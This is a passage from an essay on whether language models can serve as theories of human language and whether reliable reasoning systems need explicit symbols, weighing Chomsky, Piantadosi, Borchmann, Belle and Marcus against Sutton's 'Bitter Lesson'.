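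Piantadosi's third step is a how-possibly explanation, and it weakens the claim that grammar can't be learned without inborn constraints. The fourth step needs a how-actually explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that such an explanation requires a model that takes the same kind of input as people, broadly predicts their behaviour, and has inner workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level. They conclude that current models don't meet these conditions.

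Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, avoids the problem by redefining the subject. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he takes a language to be everything that people say and write, and accepts an analysis only if someone can use it to produce the language. A model that writes good English then needs no resemblance to the brain. But this changes the question instead of answering it, since Chomsky wants to explain an ability of people. The participants therefore accept different evidence:

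| Position | What a theory should do | Evidence they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky and colleagues | Explain why human languages are as they are | What people can and cannot learn |
| Katzir | Explain how children learn so much from so little | Knowledge after a child's amount of language |
| Piantadosi | Predict what people say and accept | Accuracy of working programs |
| Borchmann | Reproduce the language | The text a system writes |
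| Futrell and Mahowald | Find structure that helps explain both people and models | Controlled training and changes to internal vectors |

### The engineering dispute

A network could be useless as a theory of the mind and still be the best way to build a question-answering system. Engineers disagree about whether such a system should also contain explicit symbols. Belle and Marcus argue that it should, for roughly these reasons:

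1. Valid reasoning doesn't depend on the names involved. An argument about Rex and Tom must also work for Fido and Felix.
2. Language models can do well on familiar problems and fail when somebody changes the details.
3. A network that only assigns probabilities can always give some probability to an answer that breaks a rule.
4. So reliable reasoning needs a separate component that applies exact rules.

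The second premise is now poorly supported. Belle and Marcus's evidence for it comes from studies from 2025 and earlier, and models have since improved so much at mathematics and other long reasoning tasks that the failures in those studies are a poor guide to current systems. The third premise doesn't depend on how good the models are, and it matters most where a single error has serious consequences. But it is a stronger argument for exact checking of the output than for adding symbols in general. Belle and Marcus note that networks may break rules that were part of their training, and they don't think explicit symbols are enough to make a system trustworthy.

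The best-known case against built-in knowledge is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton writes, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and more general methods that could use much more computing power overtook them. He concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure instead of the structure they have already discovered.

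The history of parsing fits this pattern well, as does the shrinking advantage of syntax trees in larger language models. But the lesson generalizes from past cases and concerns the long run, so a grammar may still be useful to somebody who has 600 training questions and needs a working system this year. The lesson also doesn't rule out all designed structure, since people designed the transformer too.

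Sutton's argument also counts less against solvers than against grammars. He names learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. A theorem prover mostly searches, using general rules of inference, whereas a hand-written grammar of English contains what linguists know about English. Belle and Marcus could therefore be right about solvers even if Sutton is right about grammars.

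The two sides also give different weight to the same results. Belle and Marcus think one clear failure matters, because a model that fails after a small change to a puzzle doesn't reason reliably. Sutton gives more weight to the trend over many years, and sees a failure that disappears in the next model as further support for the lesson. Language models that write and run code make the disagreement harder to resolve. Belle and Marcus count them as neuro-symbolic, but someone who agrees with Sutton can reply that the model learned from data how to write the code and when to use it.
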